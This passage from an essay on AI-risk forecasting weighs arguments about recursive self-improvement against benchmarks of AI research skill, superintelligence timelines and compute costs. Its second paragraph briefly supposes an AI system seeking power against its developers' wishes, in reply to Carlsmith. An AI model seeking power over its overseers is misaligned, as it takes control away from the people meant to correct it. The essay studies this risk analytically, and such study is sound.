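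In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor put more emphasis on the case in which their forecast would fail. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He said people should take this prospect seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) list the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the questions that need evidence. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of social transformation.

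This seems a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will transform the whole economy in a year or two, but it is a weaker reply to Carlsmith. A hospital that buys an AI system needs time to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators. A system seeking power against its developers' wishes wouldn't need anyone's approval, although it would still need access to computers, money or people, and cautious institutions might give it less of each.

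### How well AI does AI research

Thorstad's objection and Narayanan's exception make it important to know how well AI can do AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of this, the choice of experiments. Its eight tasks cover areas such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every test, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back, and the model then decides what to try next. This separates judgement about experiments from skill at programming. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used in AI.

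At least two human experts attempted each task under the same limits, 24 in all, and the best human attempt became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated a compute multiplier, the computing time the best human needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. The multiplier was 0.03 for GPT-4, from 2023, and 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus typically needed less than half the expert's computing time. An Opus attempt cost $282 on average, and a human attempt cost $9,123.

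Engineers have built a machine that chooses experiments more efficiently than skilled researchers on tasks like these, so the result settles the narrow question of whether such a machine is technologically possible.

The trend is evidence about speed. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final scores, regardless of how much computing each attempt used. On that measure the doubling time was 14.6 months, with no significant sign of acceleration. Models were reaching expert-level results much sooner, but the quality of their best results wasn't rising any faster. An intelligence explosion would presumably need results well beyond what experts achieve.

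The models' methods were also unoriginal. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how new their ideas were. Most either followed a known recipe or combined known parts, and none contained a part that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so this is weaker evidence of a gap between models and people than it might seem. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent something new.

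Real research also lacks the clear, quick scores that these tasks provide. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. With so few tasks, chance could explain the drop, and no human expert tried the harder version.

*TasteVal* gives each model its problem, so it can't show whether models choose good problems. Three other studies suggest that they are worse at that:

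- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.
- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the estimated agreement among the researchers was 77 per cent.
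- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from models that could see only the literature up to 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of that work but fell far behind in their concrete approaches.

The tests by Baig and by Zhong reward agreement with human researchers, so a model would also lose marks for disagreeing with them when its judgement was better. Hall and Myers's comparison is less open to that objection and supports the same conclusion. If models improve more slowly at choosing problems than at choosing experiments, people may remain the bottleneck in AI research for some time after models have overtaken them at the rest of the work.

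### Dates, chips and money

The AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts dates from assumptions about AI research. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, its median date for superintelligence is mid-2030. When they used the growth rate from *TasteVal*, the median moved to late 2028, and the probability that better choice of experiments would by itself make progress accelerate, even without more chips, rose from 51 to 88 per cent.

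Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that judgement about experiments improves as fast in a large laboratory running thousands of chips in parallel as it does in tests on one chip. It also leaves out the choice of problems. The exercise is most useful for showing how sensitive such dates are to their inputs, since changing one input moved the median by more than a year and a half.

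A broader measure shows rapid progress but cannot predict when a superintelligent agent will appear. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, whereas models without such reasoning improved by about 6 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, above the earlier trend. The trend can be extended to 2030, but nobody knows what score a superintelligent agent would get, or whether the index's benchmarks could distinguish such an agent from a system that is only very good at benchmarks.

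Progress on this scale has relied partly on ever larger training runs, which cannot keep growing at the same rate for long. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed, and Jaffe and Sherburn price an hour on one at $2.50. The run of 10^29 operations that Forethought projected for GPT-6 would use a power station's output for four months and, at that price, cost about $70 billion. After five years of fourfold annual growth, a run would be about a thousand times larger. With the same chips, it would need about a third of the world's electricity for four months and cost $70 trillion, more than half of the world's annual economic output.

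These figures overstate the problem because chips will become cheaper and more efficient, but probably not by a factor of a thousand within five years. The growth in computing will therefore have to slow. Whether AI progress slows with it depends on software. A model that doubles its compute multiplier gets the same result from half the computing time, which is why the *TasteVal* trend matters so much to people who expect superintelligence soon.

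Shortages of chips, power and money limit what a company can build by a given year, but they don't make a superintelligent agent impossible. The brain's efficiency suggests that the computing could take far less power than it does now. Governments could also create a shortage deliberately by restricting chip sales. That would delay the dates in every forecast that relies on more computing, but it wouldn't strengthen or weaken the conditional that Yudkowsky and Soares defend.
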